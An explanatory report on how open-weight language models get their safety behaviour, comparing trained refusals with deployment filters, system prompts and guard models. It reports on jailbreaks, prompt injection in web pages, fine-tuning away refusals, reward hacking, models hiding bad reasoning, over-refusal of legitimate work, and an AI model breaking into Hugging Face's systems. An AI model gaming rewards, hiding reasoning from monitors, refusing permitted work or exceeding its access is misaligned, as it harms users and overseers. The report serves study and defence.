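# Separating safety training from deployment filters in open-weight language models

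## How an open-weight model is released, run and tested

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that determine what text the model produces for a given input. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, are available only through services that their developers control. The developer of an open-weight model usually runs such a service too, but any other company, university or individual with enough hardware can run the same weights. Many people call open-weight models "open source", but Hall notes in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that the label is loose, since developers usually keep the training data and code to themselves.

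A user who asks an open-weight model for something harmful may be refused for several reasons. The developer may have trained the weights to decline. Whoever runs the model may have forbidden the subject in a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's first message. Or a deployment filter, which is software separate from the model, may have blocked the request or replaced the answer. Someone who downloads the weights gets the trained behaviour but does not have to use the system prompt or the filter.

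### Pretraining and post-training

In pretraining, a developer starts with random weights and trains the model on an enormous amount of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) slightly better. The Chinese company Z.ai trained its GLM-5 model on 28.5 trillion tokens, up from 23 trillion for GLM-4.5, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5 Scales Up*. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, including dangerous kinds if they were in the data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards.

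Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. The developer trains it further on example conversations and through reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure rewards the better attempts at a task. Post-training can change a model a great deal without retraining it from scratch. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, with reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Most safety training also happens during post-training. The term covers any training step meant to change what the weights themselves will produce, whether it uses example refusals, rewards or the removal of dangerous material from the data.

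### What is in the download

An open-weight model is released as a folder of files. Liu's *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905*, a copy of a Moonshot release, contains the weights in 62 parts, a licence, configuration files, a deployment guide and a chat template. The chat template is the fixed format that marks which text comes from the system, the user and the model. It is short (52 lines here) and easy to overlook, but the model learned its behaviour in that format, and using a different one can change how the model behaves.

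Kimi K3 was released without a template file. It came only with Python code that builds the prompt, which many programs for running models cannot use. Within hours, other people had published a substitute template. A contributor to Moonshot AI's repository on the model-sharing site Hugging Face compared the two and found that the substitute's prompts never exactly matched the original's in conversations that declared tools. The contributor also found that the original code drops messages labeled "developer" without raising an error. Some software now uses that label for system instructions, so an operator who put safety instructions under it would be running the model without them.

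Some developers also publish a guard model, a second language model that hosts can use as a filter because it is trained to label text as allowed or not. Casper and colleagues think it is valuable to release such tools alongside the weights, but that users can trivially disable them. Licences don't have to require a filter either. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires users to obey the law, but has no clause requiring a filter. It lets anyone run, modify and redistribute the model, although companies that sell access to it need a separate agreement once their revenue passes 20 million US dollars over twelve months, and very large products must display the model's name.

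The download does not include the filters and system prompt of the maker's service, or the staff who watch for misuse and close accounts. It may also reveal little about how the model came to behave as it does because, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, an open-weight release can leave the data and development history opaque.

Developers can release a model's weights after they open the model to users as a service. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available through its apps and API (the interface through which other programs call a model) on 23 October 2026, and the weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks of safety testing with outside partners. Until the weights are released, outsiders can test only the service,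 including any filters the developer has added, so their results may not apply to the downloaded model.

### One request in three settings

Suppose someone asks for an email that impersonates a bank and requests customers' passwords.

In the maker's app, each request comes from an account the company can limit or close. A filter may check the request before it reaches the model. If the request passes, the service adds its system prompt and perhaps other text. DeepSeek's chat app, for example, adds the date, the user's location and the language. The model then produces an answer, which may be a refusal. Another filter may cut the answer short, replace it, or retract it after the user has begun to read.

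The makers' documentation confirms that their APIs have such checks. Moonshot AI's *Error codes* lists a "content_filter" error, which a caller receives when the input or the model's output triggers a content safety review. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* lists the same name among the reasons an answer can end. It also offers callers a stricter review of input and output, while everyone else gets the default checks. Callers of an API normally write their own system prompt, so even two services from one company can treat the bank email differently.

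Other companies can host the same weights behind their own software, and Microsoft's is among the better documented. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes classifiers that sort text into four categories (violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm) at four levels of severity. By default, they filter both prompts and answers from the medium level up. *Content filtering overview* extends this system to all models that Microsoft's cloud service Azure sells directly, except audio models such as Whisper. When Microsoft (2025) added the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to its catalogue, customers got the filtering by default and could opt out. The bank email fits none of the four categories well, so the response to it might depend on the weights alone. Other hosts may filter more than Microsoft does, or not at all.

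A user starts a downloaded copy with a command or two, which can be copied from Moonshot AI's page on Hugging Face, and the model runs on the user's own server. The largest models need expensive hardware, which is often rented. No company reads the request. If the user keeps the documented chat template and adds neither a filter nor a system prompt, this is the bare model, and what happens to the bank email depends only on the weights.

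| Where the request can stop | Maker's app | Another company's host | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account limits or closure | Yes, by the maker | Yes, by the host | No |
| Filter on the request | If the maker runs one | If the host or its customer runs one | Only if the user installs one |
| System prompt | The maker writes it | The host or its customer writes it | The user writes it or leaves it out |
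| Trained refusal, or a skill the weights lack | Yes | Yes | Yes, until someone alters the weights |
| Filter on the answer | If the maker runs one | If the host or its customer runs one | Only if the user installs one |
| Retraction of an answer already on screen | If the app does this | If the customer's app does this | Only if the user installs it |

Every column includes the weights, but the same weights can behave differently depending on how they are run. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, observed in August 2025 that laboratories tend to release weights with only loose instructions and leave others to convert them to new formats and compress them. Moonshot AI saw the effects when users reported odd benchmark scores for its models. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of these scores to wrong settings, but also reports widespread differences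 between the company's own API and those of other hosts. Moonshot's checks cover accuracy and tool use, not safety, but a fault that changes how a model does arithmetic could plausibly also change what it refuses. A careful test therefore names its endpoint, the service through which the tester reached the model.

### How testers score the answers

A refusal is an answer that declines the request, whatever part of the system produced it. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Two rates measure the opposite failure, which is giving a harmful answer. The unsafe rate is the share of test requests that receive an answer judged harmful. Adversarial requests are written to get around a model's safeguards, and the attack success rate is the share of them that obtain the intended harmful answer. If 12 of 300 adversarial requests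 succeed, the rate is 4%.

Someone has to decide which answers are harmful, and there are often too many for people to read. Testers therefore use a second language model as a judge. They give it the original request, the answer and written criteria, it returns a label or a score, and a program adds these up. Of the five benchmarks that Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, in *HELM Safety*, assembled in 2024 at Stanford, four rely on a judge of this kind. They range from SimpleSafetyTests, with 100 plainly unsafe prompts, to a collection of 38,961 attacks on a model. (The fifth asks multiple-choice questions about social bias, which need no judge.)

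A judge can wrongly mark a long answer as harmful because of its tone, even when the content would help nobody, or miss the harm in an answer that opens with a warning. It also receives only text, so it marks both a filter's stock message and a trained refusal as safe because neither contains anything harmful.

The choice of test requests matters as much as the choice of judge. Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Model A refuses all 200 with the same sentence. Model B gives harmful answers to 4 of the harmful requests and refuses 7 of the harmless ones. A ranking based only on harmful requests would put A first, with an unsafe rate of 0% against B's 4%, even though A answers nothing. On the harmless requests, A's over-refusal rate is 100% and B's is 7%. For this reason, Kaiyom and colleagues included XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe prompts on which the judge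 scores helpfulness as well as harm.

### Why the origin of a refusal matters

Even a good test on both kinds of request doesn't show whether the refusals came from the model's weights or from a filter. For example, a service might give harmful answers to 3 of 100 harmful requests. The model itself could be refusing the other 97, or it could be refusing only 40 while a filter catches 57 of the remaining 60. Users would see an unsafe rate of 3% in both cases, but a downloaded copy without the filter would have a rate of 3% in the first case and 60% in the second.

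A reader often cannot tell from an answer alone which part of the system produced it. An explicit error message helps, but its wording can mislead. Moonshot's API documentation attributes the message "The request was rejected because it was considered high risk" to a content safety review, while Moonshot AI's *Error reference* for its coding product lists the same message under "Blocked by model safety policy". News reports can also be ambiguous. Hall reports that after an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models. They refused to analyse some of the malicious code because of their "safety restrictions", so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead. This over-refusal had practical consequences, but "safety restrictions" could equally refer to trained weights or filters.

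The question has become more pressing as open-weight models have improved. In late 2026, *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first on Artificial Analysis's own tests, followed by Tencent's Hy4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. All four are Chinese. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's general index at its October launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, and that no earlier model with weights open or about to open had come as close to the frontier. According to Mozilla figures that Hall cites, seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight.

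A developer that discovers a problem in a closed model can patch or withdraw it. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month and which OpenAI cannot reliably recall. They also count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

Once a model's safeguards are removed, how much harm follows depends on what the model can do. When American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, it failed to run arbitrary code, the most severe outcome, on any of 41 hacking tasks, whereas the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 with their safeguards off. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is much stronger. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed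 material on cyberattacks from the training data before the open release. This affects every downloaded copy, whereas a filter on Moonshot's own servers would not. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for Kimi K3.

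## What safety training puts into the weights

Trained safety is the safe behaviour that remains when a model runs without filters or an added system prompt. If a downloaded copy run this way refuses to write an email impersonating a bank, the weights are enough to produce the refusal.

Models pick each token partly at random, so one copy may refuse the email seven times out of ten. The refusal rate is what persists, and a single answer is weak evidence of it. The template also needs checking because it can contain instructions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a format whose system message sets how long the model reasons. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the system prompt for the most thorough reasoning mode of DeepSeek's V4 models opens with an instruction to question every assumption. Neither instruction concerns what to refuse, so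 both can stay in a test of the bare model. An instruction to avoid some subject should be removed before the test, since any user can delete it in a text editor.

### The training methods

Before pretraining, a developer can make a model safer by deleting hazardous material from the training text. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o. OpenAI's companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), adds that the company cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Unlike deployment filters, these filters are applied to the training text.

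Removing text from the training data doesn't teach a model to refuse. If asked about a subject it never read about, the model may give a confident wrong answer. This method also works better for specialised knowledge than for everyday skills. A model that can write a polite letter and knows what banks do can write a fake email from a bank, and no developer would remove either ability.

Supervised fine-tuning teaches refusal directly. The developer pairs a request with the answer it wants, which for the bank email might be two sentences that decline and offer advice on spotting fraud. Training then raises the probability of each token in that answer, given the request and the tokens before it. This is the same next-token prediction used in pretraining, applied to a small set of chosen examples. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) warns in its general account of the method that narrow data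 can leave a model unable to handle new situations. For example, a model trained only to refuse requests to impersonate a bank might still impersonate a parcel company.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, with the better one labelled. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) summarises the main versions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's choices are used to train a reward model, which scores the language model's new answers during training. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Constitutional AI replaces much of the human labelling with a model that criticises answers according to written rules.

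Reinforcement learning with a safety reward lets the model learn from its own attempts. DeepSeek's version, called GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to one question and compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to the bank request. Four refuse and earn a reward of 1, and twelve provide the fraudulent email and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each refusal has an advantage of about +1.73 and each fraudulent email about −0.58. If all 16 answers comply and earn 0, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the request. This is one reason to start with supervised examples, which can teach a model to produce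 its first refusals.

OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, also learn from a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) calls this deliberative alignment. In the recipe OpenAI published in 2024, a model first answers requests with the policy text in its prompt, and a judge model selects the answers that apply the policy well. OpenAI then trains the model on those answers with the policy text removed, so that it has to recall the rules. The guard model gpt-oss-safeguard instead reads a policy each time it labels something, so its operator can change the rules by editing a document, whereas changing a trained policy takes more training.

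### DeepSeek-R1: a safety reward near the end

DeepSeek built R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, in several stages. It fine-tuned a pretrained model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. It used the resulting model to help assemble 804,745 examples, then fine-tuned the pretrained model on them. About 600,000 concern reasoning. The rest cover tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and include data reused from the earlier DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek doesn't describe any of these examples as refusals, though the reused data may contain some.

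The safety reward comes in the last stage, a second round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with model-written answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under its guidelines, and trained a reward model to tell the two apart. It trained a separate reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, using DeepSeek-V3 to judge which answer in each pair was better. The helpfulness model scores only R1's final answer, while the safety model scores the reasoning as well.

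Each general question in this stage was in either the safety set or the helpfulness set, and R1 received only the matching reward. On a safety question, a curt refusal could score as well as a careful and informative answer if the reward model rated both as safe. Only the helpfulness questions would train R1 not to refuse too much.

DeepSeek used the general questions and their rewards, including the safety reward, only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. If DeepSeek kept the earlier round's 32 questions per step, those 400 steps covered at most 12,800 questions, including mathematics and code. The general data contained 66,000 questions on helpfulness and 12,000 on harmlessness, so a proportional sample would have included fewer than 2,000 on harmlessness. DeepSeek kept this period short because longer training against a reward model led to reward hacking,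 in which a model scores well without doing what the developer wanted. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems.

DeepSeek also released R1-Zero, which it trained from the same pretrained model with rewards only for correct answers and correct format. Comparing R1 with R1-Zero on harmful requests would show the combined effect of R1's other training stages, but it couldn't isolate the effect of the safety reward. DeepSeek rates R1's inherent safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and says it is much better when the company's filter is running.

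### gpt-oss: a policy, a hierarchy and untouched reasoning

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. It called their documentation a model card, rather than the system card it writes for its own products, because other developers would build the systems around these models. OpenAI warns in the card that some of those developers will need to add safeguards to match the protection in its own services.

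Besides filtering the pretraining data, OpenAI used deliberative alignment to teach the models to refuse disallowed requests and resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. The card's section on safety training describes this in one sentence and doesn't give the number of examples. The card has more detail on the results. A judge model scored the answers, and the table gives the scores for gpt-oss-120b as unsafe rates.

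| OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b | Lowest unsafe rate in any category | Highest unsafe rate in any category |
|---|---|---|
| Standard disallowed requests | 0% | 3.3% |
| Known jailbreaks added to such requests | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Harder, longer conversations | 3.3% | 30.8% |

The 30.8% figure is for non-violent illicit requests, a category that would probably include the bank email. OpenAI designed the harder conversations to resemble real use, and considers the standard set too easy to measure further progress. The jailbreak test builds on the standard set, which may be why its rates are so low. All these figures describe the models' default behaviour, so they come close to measuring the bare model.

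OpenAI also trained the models to follow an instruction hierarchy, using examples of conflicting messages to teach them to put the system message above the developer's message and the developer's above the user's. The training worked only partly. In a test where a user tries to make the model output a phrase that the system message forbids, gpt-oss-120b avoided the phrase 78% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 64%, compared with 92% for OpenAI's closed model o4-mini. This kind of training complicates the definition of trained safety because the weights contain the tendency to obey a system message but not the restrictions in that message. A test of the model without its system message would therefore miss a restriction that the weights help to enforce.

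DeepSeek's safety reward covers the model's written reasoning as well as its answer. OpenAI, by contrast, put no direct training pressure on gpt-oss's reasoning, because earlier research had found that models punished for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and still misbehave. As a result, gpt-oss's reasoning may break OpenAI's policies. OpenAI tells developers to filter or summarise the reasoning before showing it to users, but anyone who runs a downloaded copy can read all of it.

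A tester therefore has to decide whether to score the reasoning as well as the answer. This choice can change the result substantially, even for a model whose reasoning received safety training. In DeepSeek's results on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, R1 without its filter scored 58% for safety with its reasoning hidden and 35% with the reasoning included.

When OpenAI decided to release the weights, it assumed that attackers could fine-tune away the model's refusals. It therefore made its own version of gpt-oss-120b, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests and training it further in biology or hacking. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even this version did not reach the company's "High" threshold for dangerous capability. It is harder to establish how much the filtering of pretraining data contributed. Measuring this directly would require training a second model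 on the unfiltered text, and pretraining gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

### What developers leave out

DeepSeek's account of R1 is fairly detailed, but important parts are missing. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives one point for each kind of information a developer discloses. DeepSeek earned two of the nine points for risks and the steps taken to reduce them, one for listing the risks it had considered and one for disclosing that it used reinforcement learning to reduce risk. It earned no points for disclosing which risks this training addresses, the results before and after it, or the names of outside evaluators.

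Stanford CRFM also found no disclosure of where DeepSeek gets its human-written data or what instructions it gives the people who produce it. R1's safety reward model was trained on 106,000 labelled answers, but readers have little information about what counted as safe or unsafe.

Stanford's transparency report doesn't credit DeepSeek for safety evaluations either, even though *DeepSeek-R1* contains a long chapter of them. This is probably because Stanford asks for results published alongside the model. R1 came out in January 2025, and the chapter uses benchmark scores from that April. The chapter also compares R1 with and without its filter, rather than with and without safety training as Stanford asks, so it doesn't show what the training added.

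*DeepSeek-V4*, the report on DeepSeek's 2026 models, covers the subject in less detail, and its table of contents has no heading for safety training or safety tests. The section on pretraining data describes a filter for web pages, but it is meant to remove automatically generated and templated text. For post-training, DeepSeek made separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, then combined them through distillation (training one model on the outputs of others). The combined model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists assign to each token.

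This process replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage that DeepSeek used for the preceding model, V3.2. DeepSeek also dropped reward models that output a single number, the type that supplied R1's safety reward. The language model itself now grades answers to open-ended tasks against written criteria. Some of those criteria may well concern safety, and one of the specialists may have learned to refuse, but neither appears in the report's outline.

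If a technical report doesn't mention safety measures, that is weak evidence that the developer took none. According to DeepSeek's policy pages, which Stanford quotes, the company removes hate speech, pornography and violence from its training data, but the V4 report's section on data doesn't mention this. Moonshot's figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without material on cyberattacks are more useful because they show what one safety measure changed.

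### Which layers carry refusal

Outsiders can make this kind of comparison if they have both a safety-trained model and the model it started from. Zong and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, used two such pairs to find out which weights make a model refuse. They copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into the original model and counted how many harmful requests the hybrid refused. Nothing else changed, so any new refusals had to come from the copied weights.

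The safety-trained model in one pair is RealSafe-R1-7B, which was made by training a small model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 on about 15,000 examples, roughly 10,000 of them plainly harmful requests and 5,000 jailbreaks. The other pair is Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and a safety-trained relative. For each of three benchmarks, the researchers kept 30 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered. A hybrid's score on each benchmark therefore ranges from 0, if copying the weights transfers none of the refusal behavior, to 30, if it transfers all of it.

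These models have about 30 layers, each with two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes the information at each token separately. Copying the MLP weights transferred far more refusals than copying the attention weights.

| Weights copied into the untrained model | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe pair, all attention weights | 5 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
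| RealSafe pair, all MLP weights | 19 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Llama pair, all attention weights | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Llama pair, all MLP weights | 21 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

The researchers then divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and added them one at a time, always choosing the block that produced the most new refusals. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, one for each pair and benchmark. In a larger test of the RealSafe pair with 100 harmful requests, these layers alone produced only 13 refusals, compared with 61 for all the MLP weights. Six of the seven blocks produced 64 refusals, and adding the seventh lowered the total to 61.

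Over-refusal transferred along with the useful refusals. The hybrid with all of RealSafe's MLP weights also refused 33 of 100 harmless requests, while the one with its attention weights refused 2. The researchers selected these requests to bring out over-refusal, so 33% is not the rate to expect in ordinary use. The result suggests that RealSafe's training put over-refusal and useful refusal in much the same weights.

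The result for MLP weights is less striking than it looks, because copying them replaces much more of the network than copying the attention weights does. By the models' published dimensions, MLP weights outnumber attention weights about seven to one in the RealSafe pair and four to one in the Llama pair. The safety-trained Llama model also started from Meta's instruction-tuned version, but the researchers copied its weights into the purely pretrained one, so some of what they moved could be Meta's general training as an assistant. Both pairs are also tiny compared with a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. There is good evidence that refusal can be moved by copying weights, but only suggestive evidence that it is located around layer 8.

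### Refusals that no one intended

A model can also refuse when no one trained it to. DeepSeek noticed that some web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and was concerned that its own model might indirectly pick up knowledge from them. A model could also learn to imitate any refusals posted on such pages.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models by fine-tuning them on R1's roughly 800,000 supervised examples, and it describes no safety reward for any of them. If one of these models refuses a harmful request, it may have learned to do so from refusals in the reused DeepSeek-V3 data. It may also have learned this before distillation. The largest of the six started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse such requests.

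Such a refusal persists in the bare model, so it is trained safety by the definition above. It may not have come from safety training, however, because that term covers only steps meant to change what the model will produce. Crawling the web for general knowledge is not such a step, even if the developer knows that the crawl contains another company's refusals. Meta's training of Llama was such a step, so its effects still count as the product of Meta's safety training after DeepSeek builds on Llama.

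A refusal counts as a result of safety training if the step that produced it was meant to make the model refuse, even if nobody wanted that particular refusal. RealSafe's makers presumably didn't want it to refuse harmless requests, but those refusals still count because they are side effects of such a step.

Whether a developer trained refusals on purpose or picked them up by accident doesn't change how a downloaded copy answers, but it matters to anyone judging the developer's work or predicting how the next version will behave. A developer that trains refusals on purpose can choose which subjects they cover and test the result. If the refusals were accidental, the developer may not know they exist and could lose them the next time it changes its training data.

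Testing an earlier copy of the weights might show whether a refusal habit began in pretraining or safety training, which tests of the finished model can't show. If the pretrained model declines the bank email before any post-training, the habit can't have begun in safety training. But a pretrained model may continue the request instead of answering it, so the tester has to set up the text as a conversation, and the wording of that setup can affect how often the model refuses.

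## Filters, system prompts and other parts added at deployment

A deployment filter works outside the model, so it can stop the bank email even if the model would have written it. With a system prompt, the model still produces the answer. Some services also rewrite a user's request before the model receives it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) treats this as close to filtering. The paper reports on a meeting of more than 45 AI experts that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024.

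### Where filters sit

An input filter checks a request before the model answers. It can look for violations of the service's rules and attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Artificial Analysis points out in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* that blocking a request early also saves the cost of running the main model.

An output filter checks the answer, so it can catch harm that the request didn't reveal. For example, an innocent request for a sample customer notice might produce something that works as a fraudulent bank email. The drawback is that the service must either delay the text until the filter has checked it or show it immediately and risk having to retract it. OpenAI sometimes runs its slower checks alongside the conversation, which keeps the service fast and still lets the company intervene if a check finds something unsafe.

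When a model searches the web or uses websites, a filter can also check the search query, the pages that come back and the model's next action. Web pages may contain prompt injections, which are instructions planted to take control of a model. Microsoft's Prompt Shields checks documents for these and can scan the responses of some tools, according to Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*. OpenAI's browsing agent Operator, released in January 2025, had a separate model that paused it when suspicious content appeared on the screen. François and colleagues warn that checking each step separately can miss harm that several steps cause together, such as when an agent moves a large sum in payments that each look ordinary. A filter on search results can also keep a subject out of an answer without any refusal, because the model never receives the pages.

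### From word lists to guard models

The simplest kind of filter is a keyword list, which blocks text containing certain words or phrases. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails service includes such filters. Keyword lists are fast and easy to inspect, but they ignore context. A list containing "kill" would block a question about killing a computer process, while the bank email might contain no suspicious words. Some image filters similarly compare a file's digital fingerprint with a database of known illegal images, so they miss new ones.

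A small classifier learns from examples. OpenAI trains its traditional classifiers on thousands of texts that it has labelled safe or unsafe under a policy. The classifier never receives the policy and infers it from the labels, so changing the policy requires more training. Classifiers can also learn biases from their examples. Early versions of Google's Perspective API rated comments as more toxic if they contained words such as "Muslim" or "gay". François and colleagues attribute this to training data in which those words often appeared in abuse.

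Guard models are usually larger and slower than classifiers such as Prompt Guard, which detects jailbreaks and prompt injections. Prompt Guard has 86 million parameters, whereas Google's ShieldGemma guard models have between 2 and 27 billion. NVIDIA describes a guard model that takes a prompt, optionally with an image and an answer, and returns safety labels and a list of the categories violated. Some guard models leave more of the decision to the host. According to Mozilla's documentation page *Qwen3Guard*, that model can label text "Controversial" as well as "Safe" or "Unsafe", so the host has to decide how to handle controversial text.

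Services can combine these filters. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small classifiers to find text on the subject, then has a larger reasoning model review only that text. Many false alarms from the small classifiers are acceptable because the larger model checks them. Even with this two-step process, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computing power in some launches before October 2025.

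### How gpt-oss-safeguard labels text

OpenAI's guard model gpt-oss-safeguard comes in two sizes, each fine-tuned from the corresponding gpt-oss model. The host gives it a written policy and a text to classify, and the model writes out its reasoning before returning a label. If the policy forbids help with fraud but allows education about it, the model should conclude that the bank email request is meant to deceive customers and label it unsafe. It should label as safe a question about how to recognise such an email. The label has no effect until the host's other software acts on it, for example by blocking the request.

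Artificial Analysis wrote a roughly one-page policy for its own tests of the model. The policy distinguishes requests for harmful help from harmless mentions of sensitive topics, such as in news or fiction. It then lists nine forbidden areas, including fraud, and gives six correctly labeled examples.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results on three tests. In the internal test, the model received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it gave the right label under every one. The other two tests use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are really unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe texts that the model flags):

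F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Model | Right under every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal guard model) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
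| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The score of 46.3% partly reflects the strict marking. If a model was right 93% of the time under each of ten policies and its errors were independent, it would be right under all ten only about 48% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies in its test. Fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b as a guard model raised its score on this test by almost 14 percentage points, but raised its F1 score by less than 3 points on each of the public sets. Model size made little difference, and the smaller guard model did slightly better than the larger one on ToxicChat.

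OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that gpt-oss-safeguard may be too slow to check everything on a large platform. The written reasoning from gpt-oss-safeguard can contain invented material or depart from the policy it was given, so a host can't treat it as a reliable explanation of the label.

The text under review may also contain instructions aimed at the guard model. OpenAI tested the guard models as chatbots, with a user trying to obtain a phrase that the system message forbids. The larger model avoided the phrase 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, both less often than the gpt-oss models they came from. The test doesn't show how often an instruction hidden in a text would change the label the guard model gives that text, but the result gives hosts a reason to check.

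### Comparing guard models

Artificial Analysis compared guard models from companies including Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA and OpenAI. It partnered with NVIDIA but says it conducted the analysis independently. Each model labelled the same 7,232 prompts: 1,699 from WildGuardTest, 5,083 from ToxicChat and all 450 from XSTest. ToxicChat consists of real requests to a public chatbot, about 7% of them toxic. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, and many of the safe ones contain words that suggest danger.

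The main score is the average F1 across the three sets. Artificial Analysis also reports recall and specificity (the share of safe prompts that a guard model allows). These figures matter because F1 depends heavily on the share of prompts that are harmful. The table shows this with two invented guard models. Guard A has 90% recall and 90% specificity, while guard B has 70% recall and 99% specificity.

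| Result | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe ToxicChat prompts missed, of about 356 | 36 | 107 |
| Safe ToxicChat prompts blocked, of about 4,727 | 473 | 47 |
| F1 on ToxicChat | 56% | 76% |
| F1 on XSTest | 89% | 82% |

B has the higher F1 score on ToxicChat even though it misses three times as many unsafe prompts as A, because most of the prompts there are harmless and A blocks ten times as many harmless prompts as B. On XSTest, where nearly half the prompts are unsafe, A has the higher F1 score.

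Artificial Analysis found the same trade-off among real guard models and concluded that none is best for every use. It suggests high recall for medical tools and child safety, and high specificity for social platforms and creative tools. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, which evaluates 14 models on 79,331 samples, instead treats recall as the critical measure, on the grounds that missed harm is the greater risk. Recall doesn't count harmless content that is wrongly blocked, so a guard model that blocks everything has a recall of 100%.

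Artificial Analysis measured delay by timing 450 prompts per model, sent one at a time. It ran all the models on its own powerful servers except OpenAI's moderation service, which it had to reach through OpenAI's API, so the times are not quite comparable. Delays could also differ for a busy service that sends many requests at once. Some models are listed twice, with and without written reasoning, to show how much time the reasoning adds and how much it improves accuracy.

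All the tests use only prompts, so they show how well a guard model would work as an input filter. A model that recognises harmful requests may be worse at recognising harmful answers. WildGuard, one of the guard models, comes from the institute that made WildGuardTest, which may give it an advantage on that set.

### Cases near the boundary

Some parts of a system are hard to classify as safety training or deployment. A useful test is to run the model without filters, a system prompt or other added parts. If the behaviour disappears, it belongs to deployment.

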